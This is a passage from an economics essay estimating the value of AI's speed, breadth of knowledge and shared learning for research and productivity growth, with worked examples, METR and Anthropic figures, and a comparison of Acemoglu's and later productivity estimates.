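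METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

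Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training the final models. He calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the model he uses, doubling the pace of software progress requires researchers to become 3.5 times as productive if computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, but only twice as productive if that computing power also doubles. The dispute is partly about definitions, because the extra computers belong in an estimate of AI's total effect on output if the company bought them because of AI, but not in an estimate of the value of speed alone.

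### Why researchers speed up more than research

A doubling looks small compared with how much AI helps individual researchers. Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate the gain in research labour that could have produced it.

| What speeds up | Factor |
|---|---|
| Overall progress in AI capabilities | about 2 |
| Improvements in software, if the growth of training compute is unchanged | 2 to 3 |
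| Research labour, if experiments matter as much as labour | 4 to 9 |
| Research labour now that the easiest ideas have gone | about 10 |
| Research labour, according to Anthropic staff | about 12 |

The last two rows agree well, but this is weak confirmation because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and the staff's figure comes from informal self-reports. METR (2026) had criticised the small sample and wording of an earlier Anthropic survey on how staff use AI, and pointed to its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

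Amdahl's law also applies within a researcher's working day. A commenter discussing Thomas Kwa's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic points out that if half of the work isn't coding and can't go any faster, even instant coding can only double the amount of useful code.

Experiments can measure the gain in labour more reliably. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and asked to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the comparison was with an older model, the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But the pilot counted only active human time, so it does not show how much sooner a project would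 finish if people also had to wait for computers.

We can use the figures for Anthropic to estimate the effect of still faster AI. Suppose researchers have become ten times as productive and overall progress has doubled. Amdahl's law fits these numbers if labour originally accounted for 56 percent of the time. Then making researchers 100 times as productive would raise the speed-up only from 2 to 2.2, and no further gain in their productivity could raise it above 2.25. A formula like Greenblatt's, in which extra labour always helps, can fit the same numbers with an exponent of 0.3. It gives a speed-up of 4 when researchers are 100 times as productive, and sets no upper limit on the speed-up.

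We cannot tell from one observation which formula is right. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which is evidence against a ceiling as low as 2.25. But Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including details of the bottlenecks.

### Pricing speed in ordinary industries

Outside research, estimating the value of speed requires knowing how much time AI saves on the longest chain of steps and how much finishing a day sooner is worth. For example, suppose a company is planning a warehouse that will be worth $20 million when it opens. The project takes 24 months, including six for design and paperwork. If AI does those six months of work ten times as fast, the warehouse opens 5.4 months sooner. At an interest rate of 6 percent a year, the earlier opening is worth at most $540,000 to the company, and less after accounting for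 the builders' bills, which also fall due sooner. If AI also cuts the cost of the design work from $400,000 to $100,000, a cost ratio would include only that $300,000 saving, even though the earlier opening could be worth more.

Economists would need several measurements to repeat this calculation across an industry:

- how long each step takes from start to finish, including time spent waiting
- which steps determine the finishing date
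- what an earlier finish is worth to the buyer
- whether the slow steps can handle more work

AI could make waiting times longer. If every developer can prepare planning applications in a few days, the planning office may receive far more of them and take longer to decide each one.

Economists have not yet combined these measurements for AI. Most trials record people's working time on short tasks, which is weak evidence of when a whole project finishes. A better trial would randomly assign AI to entire projects and follow them to completion, but companies run few comparable projects and some take years. Accounting records usually track wages and hours more closely than time spent waiting for a reply or a permit.

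Existing prices for speed are an imperfect guide to its value. A customer may pay extra for express service to get ahead of a competitor, but that advantage disappears if everyone becomes equally fast. The value of the time saved may also be unknown. GitHub's rewrite took 14.5 weeks instead of an estimated one to two years, making it about 4 to 7 times as fast, but the company has not published what having the new program sooner was worth.

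Faster work matters most for economic growth when that work is research. If every new product reached the market a year earlier, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would get a one-time gain of only about 2 percent. Faster research can raise the growth rate itself because new discoveries build on earlier ones. Jones attributes most of the long-run growth in US income, about 2 percent a year, to new and better ways of doing things. If research in every field moved twice as fast, that growth would rise to roughly 4 percent.

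Reaching 30 percent growth would require research to move about 13 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, an individual project could speed up that much only if experiments, construction and all other work took less than 8 percent of the original time. Where they take more, explosive growth from research would also require running many more projects at once or making each discovery with fewer experiments.

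## Estimating the value of wider knowledge and faster learning

Knowing more may reduce the number of experiments a researcher has to run, while working faster does not. AI could know more than any person and learn from far more experience, which could also make ordinary work cheaper and better. These advantages are harder to value than speed because nobody has ever had them to the same degree, so no employer has paid a wage for them.

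### Knowing more than any specialist

Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that progress makes further progress harder, because each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors respond to this "burden of knowledge" by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly. Both responses reduce what one person can achieve alone, so inventors rely more on teams. In a 2005 version of the paper, Jones tested six predictions of the theory on data about individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all six.

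An AI model can draw on the literature of every field at once. Jones suggests in his later work on AI that this breadth may be an essential advantage, because one person can know only a shrinking share of what humanity knows.

Eliminating the extra years of study would probably bring only a modest gain. If inventors retire at 65 and start their careers at 30 instead of 25, they work for 35 years instead of 40, so removing the delay would raise each inventor's lifetime output by about 14 percent. Narrow specialisation could hold back research much more. An institute with one specialist in each of 100 fields has 4,950 possible pairs of collaborators, far more than could work together, and some of the pairs that never meet might have made a discovery.

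The ordinary cost ratio already includes part of the value of breadth. Suppose a company that makes medical implants needs advice that combines materials science, immunology and patent law. Three specialists, each paid $150 an hour, spend four hours on their own part and four hours explaining it to the others, which costs $3,600. If an AI system gives equally good advice for $60, λ is 60. Counting only the specialists' own work would give 30, so breadth doubles the ratio here, and adding a bonus for breadth would count it twice.

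The ratio leaves out ideas that no team would have had. It also doesn't show whether too much knowledge is what holds research back. *Against the burden of knowledge* argues that something is making progress harder but that we don't know what. New ideas may face growing barriers before they become products, or scientific institutions may waste the extra money they receive. If either explanation is right, an AI that has read everything will speed up progress less than Jones's theory implies.

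### Learning once and copying the result

Each person has to learn a skill separately, while an AI developer can train a model once and run many copies of it. Erdil and Besiroglu list this as one reason AI could be more productive than people for the same amount of computation.

Suppose a million nurses each need ten hours of training in a new procedure, and their time costs $40 an hour. Training them costs $400 million, or $400 per nurse. If teaching the procedure to an AI model costs $5 million, the cost per copy is $5 when a million copies use it and $5,000 when only a thousand do. Training the AI costs less per worker only when more than 12,500 copies use the procedure, so the cost advantage is greatest for skills that many workers need.

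Developers can also test many versions of a model and copy only the best, whereas employers have to hire from a population that varies widely in intelligence, conscientiousness and communication skills. Differences among workers give a rough idea of the gain. If workers' output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 percent of the average, the best of 1,000 workers produces about twice the average. The best of a million produces about 2.5 times the average, so choosing from a thousand times as many candidates raises output by only about a quarter. The gain would be larger in jobs where output is more unequal.

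AI adds the ability to copy skills that people can't fully write down. Written knowledge, including code, was easy to copy long before AI. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, made more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times as fast, in just under four weeks. Any laboratory can use the improved code, but that would also be true if human programmers had written it.

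In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the innovation economist Matt Clancy points out that an AI may have to learn some jobs as slowly as a human apprentice, because the work produces data only that fast. Even so, a trade that normally trains 10,000 apprentices would need only one AI system to complete the apprenticeship.

Many copies could also learn at the same time and share their experience. Suppose a technician does 200 repairs a year, while 10,000 AI systems working at the same pace do 2 million. The systems' combined experience doubles about 13 more times than the technician's. If each doubling cut costs by 20 percent, the systems' repairs would cost about a twentieth as much as the technician's, or about two fifths as much if the improvement stopped after four doublings. The value of shared learning therefore depends mostly on how long the improvement continues,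 and human experience is a poor guide to that because no person does 2 million repairs.

Sharing lessons between copies also takes work, because the developer has to retrain the model or store the lessons where every copy can read them. Some lessons can't be rushed. If ten thousand systems each repair a roof today, no one will know which repairs leak until winter. Copies also share the same faults, so a mistake that might otherwise be limited to one worker could appear in every repair.

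AI may also keep learning after it reaches human level. Erdil and Besiroglu see no good reason to think the human brain is the best possible way to turn computation into ability, since humans themselves improved on earlier species. More capable software would reduce the cost of an AI that does one person's work. But to estimate the software's value beyond that saving, we would need to know how much it is worth to have abilities that no person has.

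### Extrapolating from differences among people

One way to estimate that value is to measure how much more the most able people earn or produce than average people, and extrapolate. Suppose workers who score one standard deviation above average on an ability test produce 15 percent more than average workers. The table extrapolates from this figure in three ways, with average output set at 1.

| Effect of each further standard deviation | Output at 2 | Output at 4 | Output at 20 |
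|---|---|---|---|
| Closes 15% of the gap to a ceiling of 2 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.96 |
| Adds 0.15 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 4.0 |
| Multiplies output by 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 16.4 |

At two standard deviations above average, the three patterns give almost the same estimate, and ordinary differences between workers would hide the gap. At 20 standard deviations, the largest estimate is more than eight times the smallest. Data on people can't show which pattern is right, because only about one person in 30,000 is more than four standard deviations above average. It is also unclear what a score 20 standard deviations above average would mean, because intelligence tests score people by comparing them with one another.

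Estimating from pay instead of output is easier but less reliable, because pay partly reflects how workers rank against each other. If two companies are fighting over a $100 million patent, each will pay a great deal for a slightly better lawyer. When both hire better lawyers, legal fees rise but the economy produces nothing more. Clancy gives politics and advertising as other contests in which extra intelligence on every side may bring little overall progress. High pay also depends on scarcity, and the most able workers would lose that advantage if anyone could rent an equally able AI.

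Pay can also greatly understate the value of work. A scientist whose discovery benefits millions is usually paid only a tiny part of what it is worth to them. Estimates based on pay are therefore likely to be too high for work that is mostly a contest and too low for research, which matters most for long-run growth.

### The value of a brain ten times as large

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest asking how much more economically valuable a person would be with a brain ten times larger or faster, and how much more that brain would cost to run. Their rough intuition is that a brain twice as large might be four times as valuable, but they warn that this kind of scaling could be quite naive.

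If the same rule holds at every size, value rises with the square of brain size, so a brain ten times as large is worth 100 times as much. The table shows the results if doubling the brain has a smaller effect, assuming that running costs rise in proportion to size.

| Doubling the brain multiplies value by | Value of a brain ten times as large | Value per dollar of running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 10 |
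| 3 | 38 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.38 |

If doubling a brain's size only doubles its value, a brain ten times the normal size is worth no more than ten ordinary ones. If doubling multiplies the value by less than 2, the large brain is worth less than ten ordinary ones and is a waste of money. The case for larger brains therefore depends on whether this factor is above 2. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that it is 4 but give no evidence, which would be difficult to find because no human brain is ten times the normal size.

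Their question helpfully includes costs, which comparisons between people usually leave out. But it combines brain size with speed, which probably have different effects. A brain that runs ten times as fast finishes the same reasoning sooner, while a larger one might have ideas that an ordinary brain would never reach, however much time it had. The guess also concerns one exceptional person at today's prices. If millions of AI systems had the same ability, the price of their work would fall and other tasks would become bottlenecks. In the publisher's example, producing 100 times as many translations less than doubled total output when σ was 0.5.

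### Cases in which AI has gone beyond people

Economists can also estimate what the results are worth on tasks that AI already does better than any person. Protein design is one of the easiest cases to price. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports on binders, which are proteins designed to attach to a particular target molecule. On one target, 40 percent of the designs by Anthropic's Mythos Preview model worked, compared with 3.7 percent of those people had entered in an earlier competition.

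The success rate is 11 times as high, but the saving can be much smaller. Suppose a laboratory wants one working binder, each test costs $200, and a human designer needs 80 hours at $100 an hour. The designer's time costs $8,000 and testing until a binder works costs about $5,400, or $13,400 in total. With the AI's designs, testing costs $500. But Anthropic allowed Claude to spend up to $10,000 per target on computing in its protein design work. Spending that much would bring the total to $10,500 and make λ only 1.3. If the faster biology models cut the computing bill by three quarters, λ would rise to about 4.5.

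An estimate based on a single target could also be far from typical, because Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports success rates from 0 to 90 percent across 15 targets.

Better designs could be worth much more than these savings. Suppose testing a drug in patients costs $100 million and one drug in ten succeeds, so each success costs $1 billion. If better binders raised the success rate to two in ten, the cost per success would fall by $500 million. But nobody can tell from a laboratory test of binding whether better binders would raise the success rate.

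Some results have no human price to compare with. Techmeme's *Anthropic unveils BioMysteryBench to test Claude's bioinformatics skills against human experts* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model solved about 30 percent of 23 questions that had stumped the experts, or roughly seven. The experts' cost per correct answer on those seven is infinite, and so is λ. An infinite λ obviously does not mean that the answers are infinitely valuable. A better measure of what a discovery is worth is

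*V* = *B* × *t*

where *B* is the yearly benefit of having it and *t* is how many years sooner it arrives than it otherwise would have.

Both numbers are hard to find, as an example from mathematics shows. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, had been open since 1991. People might have proved it within a few years or not for another century, so *t* is unknown. Nobody sells the theorem, so *B* has no market price, although later work that depends on it could be valuable.

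Another proof from OpenAI has a more obvious use. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that multiplying two large tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about *n* to the power 2.25 steps. Decades of earlier work had lowered the power from 3 to about 2.37. For tables with 10,000 rows, the new formula gives about a third as many steps as the previous best. Computers do such multiplications constantly, so a real saving of two thirds would be worth a great deal. But the formulas leave out constant factors, which could wipe out the saving at the sizes people use. OpenAI also proved that no method can beat 2.25. This doesn't make any computation faster, but it could save researchers years of looking for a method with a lower power.

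### The search for a new enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that Claude agents had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They picked 3,500 candidate systems from these and wrote reports on 20.

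One of the 20 came from viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, a layout that resembles part of CRISPR. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats are copied into short RNA molecules during an infection, so they probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is. No experiment has shown that the system can edit genes.

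The agents worked for almost 20,000 hours, about ten years of one person's working time. We could value that screening with a cost ratio, but the value of the discovery depends on what the enzyme system turns out to do. Suppose one such lead in 1,000 becomes a tool worth $10 billion. An average lead would then be worth $10 million, before subtracting the cost of the laboratory work that follows. If only one in 100,000 does, an average lead would be worth $100,000 before that cost. Anthropic points out that restriction enzymes, the heat-resistant enzyme behind PCR tests, and CRISPR all began as oddities that scientists noticed in nature. To estimate the odds, we would also have to count the oddities that led nowhere.

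Many biologists think that the search was the easier part of the work. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post by one biologist, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, which argued that the real discovery is working out what such a system does. If so, making leads a hundred times cheaper to find may mostly increase the number waiting to be tested in the laboratory.

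Credit for finding the pattern first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his research describes "essentially the same finding". He kept drafts of it in a private Claude account. According to Recul, he says he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and he doesn't accuse it of doing so. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more human direction and earlier knowledge than Anthropic suggests. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic denies having learned from his conversations. Outsiders can't yet compare the two findings because his work is unpublished.

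The dispute affects the estimate through *t*. If Mestre's team had already found the pattern and would have published it six months later, the agents brought the discovery forward by six months at most. The find would also be weak evidence of superhuman ability, since a doctoral student had managed it, although it could still show that AI makes such searches cheaper. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, thinks such systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them, and he pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. If their guidance was essential, only part of the find's value belongs to the AI.

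Multiplying the value of early discoveries by the number of AI systems would probably overstate the long-run gain. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that the first minds able to solve a new level of problem will find many easy successes, so they may be much more valuable at first than once such ability is common. Equally, cases from 2026 can't show what more capable systems will find later.

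### Why the value is still an open question

Before large language models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posed a version of this problem by asking what return a mind would get from investing its work in larger brains, faster brains or better designs for minds. Erdil and Besiroglu list the economic value of superhuman intelligence as an open question because the answer could considerably change their forecast. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human tasks, and would raise that probability if superhuman intelligence proved extremely powerful.

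Their reason is that the world might not need many more computers. They estimated in 2023 that all existing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, a small addition to the world's workforce. The same hardware could run only 10 million brains ten times as large, but if each did the work of 100 people, as their guess implies, the total would equal a billion workers. If doubling a brain's size multiplied its value by only 1.5, the total would fall to 38 million, and developers would do better to run ordinary-sized brains.

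The value of intelligence also affects several of their other arguments. Very able AI could find ways around shortages of energy or materials, and its large profits would give governments a stronger reason to permit its use. If intelligence is worth less than expected, investment would be lower, automation slower and restrictive laws easier to keep. Treating these obstacles as independent and multiplying their probabilities would therefore be a mistake.

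Much of the disagreement is about how far thinking can replace experiments. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu imagines putting 1,000 times as much thought into research. Engineers could then test many rocket designs at once instead of one a year, plan more informative experiments, and replace some experiments with simulations. Clancy finds this speculative and doubts that reasoning can establish very much beyond what the available data show. Besiroglu's argument is persuasive for fields such as chip design, where engineers already have accurate simulations, but weaker for biology, where even careful studies disagree. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes a genetic variant that predicted patients' response to the diabetes drug metformin in a 2011 paper but not in another study a year later. Resolving that conflict might have required a third study,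 even with better reasoning about the first two.

Slow economic growth so far doesn't show whether AI can produce large gains. Asia Times contrasts two explanations of why very capable AI has changed the economy so little. One is that bottlenecks such as poor governance limit its effect. The other, associated with the AI researcher François Chollet, is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Both predict slow growth today, but only the first implies that removing the bottlenecks would produce large gains.

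Recent theory has clarified the problem but has not estimated the value of wider knowledge and faster learning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models improvements in how much work AI does with a given amount of computing. It acknowledges that this is not really a model of rising intelligence and leaves "an important gap". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes capability, but defines it as the share of research tasks that AI can do. Under this definition, an AI counts as more capable when it takes over a task from people, but not when it has ideas no person could have.

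Jones's model at least shows when the value would matter. He assumes that σ is 0.5 and machines already do half of all research tasks and receive a third of research spending. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people still do, however capable it became. If AI took over 60 percent of those tasks, machines would also have to become about 100 times as productive at all the tasks they do. At 80 percent, a tenfold improvement would be enough. Superhuman ability therefore adds most to the estimate when AI takes over more than half of people's remaining research tasks but far from all of them.

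Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by giving teams the same projects and laboratory budgets but AI models of different ability, then counting how many experiments each team needed to reach a useful result. METR's pilot compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 in a similar way, but it measured only how much working time people saved on a single programming task.

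## Adding up the savings across the economy

Economists usually turn savings on single tasks into a figure for the whole economy with Hulten's theorem, named after the American economist Charles Hulten. For small changes,

rise in total factor productivity = cost share of the affected tasks × average cost saving

Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on production, including $5 billion on bookkeeping. If software makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper, the country saves $1 billion, or 1 percent of its total costs. It can use the freed workers and machines to produce about 1 percent more.

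The theorem requires little information. Bookkeepers may serve thousands of firms that also supply one another, but *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) explains that an activity's importance depends on its size, not on these connections. Firms' spending on bookkeeping already reflects how much a little more of it is worth to them. The theorem assumes that prices are close to costs and that the freed workers find work of about equal value. If they stay unemployed, the $1 billion gain disappears.

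### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in 2024. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) sets out his calculation as a product of four numbers.

| Input | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks worth doing with AI within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 1.24% |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 57% | 0.70% |

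A task counts as exposed if a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes. The second number comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was the cheaper choice for only 23 percent of the visual tasks it could do. The 27 percent is the average of the gains in two of the 2023 trials, 14 percent in customer service and 40 percent in writing. The calculation includes labour's share because AI saves workers' time but leaves the cost of buildings and equipment unchanged.

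Acemoglu's later version puts the limit slightly lower, at 0.66 percent over ten years. For the same share of tasks, that implies a saving of 14.4 percent of their total cost instead of 15.4 percent. In both versions, AI adds at most about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high. The trials mostly tested what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, whose results can be checked objectively. Later in the decade, more of the gains would have to come from hard-to-learn tasks, in which a good answer depends on context and judgement. He expects AI to save less on these because it has fewer clear examples of success to learn from. If hard tasks made up 22 percent of the affected work and AI saved only a quarter as much on them, his limit would fall to 0.55 percent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*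 that Acemoglu's estimate in June 2026 was still roughly 0.55 percent over a decade.

AI's greatest successes since 2024 have been in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results. This fits his distinction between easy and hard tasks, but these successes also make 27 percent look like a low estimate of the savings on easy tasks.

### Replies that change the inputs

Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and labour's share but change the other three numbers. They raise the exposed share from 20 to 60 percent, which triples the result. This is their weakest change, because the study behind it looked at the abilities that jobs require, not at tasks or shares of GDP. They raise the share worth doing with AI from 23 to 50 percent because computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year, while Acemoglu's figure holds them constant for a decade.

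They also raise the saving from 27 to 40 percent by including a programming trial that Acemoglu left out as too narrow, and by counting the gain of about 25 percent that customer service agents reached after a few months instead of the first month's 14 percent. Together, the changes give a productivity gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Their estimates range from 0.07 points a year with the lowest value for every input to 1.24 with the highest.

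A second approach is to look at earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the 1990s. But using these figures for AI assumes that it will raise productivity growth about as much as electricity or computers did, which is what the estimate is supposed to determine.

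Filippucci, Gal and Schief, of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), add forecasts of how quickly firms will adopt AI and a model of how industries supply one another. Their *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. A later version raises the range to 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract quoted by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*

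In November 2025, Anthropic used records of real work instead of trials. It had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional with and without Claude's help. Claude estimated that the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that its help reduced the time by about 80 percent. Anthropic weighted these savings by each task's share of US wages and assumed no savings on tasks missing from the sample. It calculated that if the whole economy adopted the AI of 2025 over ten years, annual growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points for labour productivity (output per hour of work) and 1.1 points for total factor productivity.

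The estimated saving of 80 percent is probably too high, since the trials Anthropic cites found savings of 56 percent at most, and in some cases AI slowed people down. Claude also had no data on how long people spent correcting its work after a conversation ended. Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, and Claude's estimates ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own estimates did. But the test covered only how long tasks take people, so it did not check Claude's estimates of how much time AI saves them.

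Anthropic corrected part of the problem in January 2026 by multiplying each saving by Claude's success rate on the task. The estimated gain in labour productivity fell from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year for conversations in the Claude app, and to 1.0 for tasks that businesses send to Claude through their own software. When Anthropic also assumed the tasks within a job are poor substitutes for one another, with a σ of 0.5, the estimates fell to 0.8 and 0.6 points.

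A footnote in the same report describes a larger uncertainty, which is how often a task must appear in the data to be counted. The new sample contained a million conversations, and Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, because that cut-off reproduced the earlier result of 1.8 points a year. A cut-off of 15 would have given about 5 points, almost three times as much. The right cut-off is unknown, but 5 points is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that AI will save time on every instance of a task even if very few people have used AI for it.

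Official forecasters have been more cautious. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, expects wider use of generative AI to raise productivity growth over the next decade. Columbia Gorge News puts the increase at 0.1 percentage points a year and quotes Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, as saying he would now assume "a bigger boost".

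Haskel and Corrado call the usual method "task accounting" and note that published estimates for labour productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year. Haskel has presented an alternative based on how much firms invest in software, research, data and other intangible assets. According to a notice for his 2026 talk from MS2Discovery, a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, his central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. This is probably the most useful new estimate of 2026, because it does not depend on guesses about which tasks AI can do. But it relies on recent investment trends, so it would miss a sudden change.

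The table shows the estimates in percentage points of growth a year. Labour productivity rises by more than total factor productivity because firms also add capital. In these models, the gain in labour productivity equals the gain in total factor productivity divided by labour's share of income. Figures converted this way are marked ≈.

| Estimate | What differs from Acemoglu's calculation | Total factor productivity | Labour productivity |
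|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | – | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Aghion and Bunel | More exposed tasks, falling computing costs, larger savings | 0.68 | ≈ 1.2 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | Adoption forecasts and links between industries | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Savings from Claude conversations, full adoption | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Savings reduced for failed tasks | ≈ 0.6–0.7 | 1.0–1.2 |
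| Anthropic, January 2026, σ = 0.5 | The same, with bottlenecks within jobs | ≈ 0.4–0.5 | 0.6–0.8 |
| CBO, 2026 | Official US forecast | 0.1 | – |
| Haskel, 2026 | Investment data instead of tasks | – | up to 1.0 (US) |

Fruits and Stout conclude that such forecasts differ more because of their assumptions than because of their data. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes that AI will affect 15 percent of US GDP within two decades and eventually save 40 percent of labour costs. Multiplying those numbers gives a saving of only 6 percent over twenty years, or about 0.3 percentage points a year, and allowing for labour's share would make it smaller.

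Acemoglu's formula cannot yield explosive growth over ten years, even with every input at its maximum. If AI could do every task and cost nothing, total costs would fall by labour's share, 57 percent, and each dollar would buy 2.3 times as much. Over ten years, that gain amounts to growth of 8.8 percent a year. For growth to average 30 percent, the whole gain would have to arrive in just over three years. A low estimate from this formula is therefore good evidence about cost savings over the next few years, but weak evidence against explosive growth from other causes.

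### So-so automation

Automation can eliminate many jobs and still add little to output when the machines are just good enough to replace workers but barely cheaper. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this so-so automation.

Suppose a supermarket has costs of $1,000 a day, including $200 for cashiers. Replacing them with self-service tills that cost $190 a day would reduce its total costs by 1 percent, and tills that cost $20 a day would reduce them by 18 percent. The cashiers lose $200 a day in wages either way. If the supermarket passes its savings on to customers, the cheap tills leave them an extra $180 a day to spend on other things, but the expensive tills leave them only $10, which creates little demand for workers elsewhere.

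In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, the displacement effect on workers is the same in both cases. But the productivity effect, which raises demand for their labour in other tasks, grows with the saving. When λ is close to 1, as it is for the expensive tills, the displacement effect is likely to be stronger, so workers as a group can lose income even though the economy produces slightly more.

### Why the switch itself may add nothing

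In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve gradually, and firms automate a task when a machine can do it at the same cost as a worker. The switch therefore saves nothing at first, so every case of automation starts out as so-so automation. By Hulten's theorem, the initial productivity gain is also zero, however large the task's share of costs.

The savings from automating a task grow after the switch to machines. Suppose a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy's costs, and machines improve at it 3 percent a year faster than people. A year after the switch, using machines saves about 3 percent of the task's cost, or 0.03 percent of all costs. After ten years, it saves 26 percent of the task's cost, or 0.26 percent of all costs.

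Switching still matters a great deal for long-run growth. Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened in the US private business sector if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines and people had still improved as they did. The sector would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023. The percentage is uncertain because the two economists used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

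Their result suggests another way to use Acemoglu's numbers. The labour that AI replaces in his estimate accounts for about 2.6 percent of all costs. If machines took over this work and then improved 3 percent a year faster than people, they would add about 0.08 percentage points a year to growth. This is close to his estimate, but his gain ends after ten years. This one would last as long as the machines kept improving and the tasks kept their share of costs. If the cost of AI's work fell by 30 percent a year, the gain would start at about 0.8 points a year. It would probably shrink soon afterwards, because tasks that become so cheap usually make up a shrinking share of total spending.

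### If AI arrives already far cheaper

AI may not overtake people gradually. One model may be unable to do a task at any price, while the next does it for a few cents, so the machine and the person never cost the same. Firms may also switch late because of laws, habits or a lack of information. Suppose they wait ten years after the costs become equal. λ is then about 1.3 if machines improve 3 percent a year faster than people, and about 1,000 if the cost of the machine's work halves every year. When firms do switch, the economy gets the savings it missed during the wait all at once.

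Switching at a λ above 1 immediately saves a fraction 1 − 1/λ of the labour cost. The table applies this formula to the task shares used by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, with labour at 57 percent of costs.

| λ when firms switch | Saving on labour | Cost reduction with Acemoglu's shares | Cost reduction with Aghion and Bunel's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.37 | 27% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
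| 2 | 50% | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 2.3% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 99% | 2.6% | 16.9% |

Increasing λ from 10 to 100 adds very little, because AI can't save more than the whole cost of the labour. The share of tasks makes a much larger difference.

In practice, a higher λ would also increase that share. At a hundredth of the human cost, AI would be worth using for nearly every exposed task, not just 23 or 50 percent of them. If firms used it for all exposed tasks, the cost reductions in the last row would rise to 11 and 34 percent. Holding the share of tasks fixed therefore understates the effect of very cheap AI. But even a 34 percent reduction would multiply output by only about 1.5, and that increase would have to happen within 19 months for growth to average 30 percent a year.

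### Where the method fails

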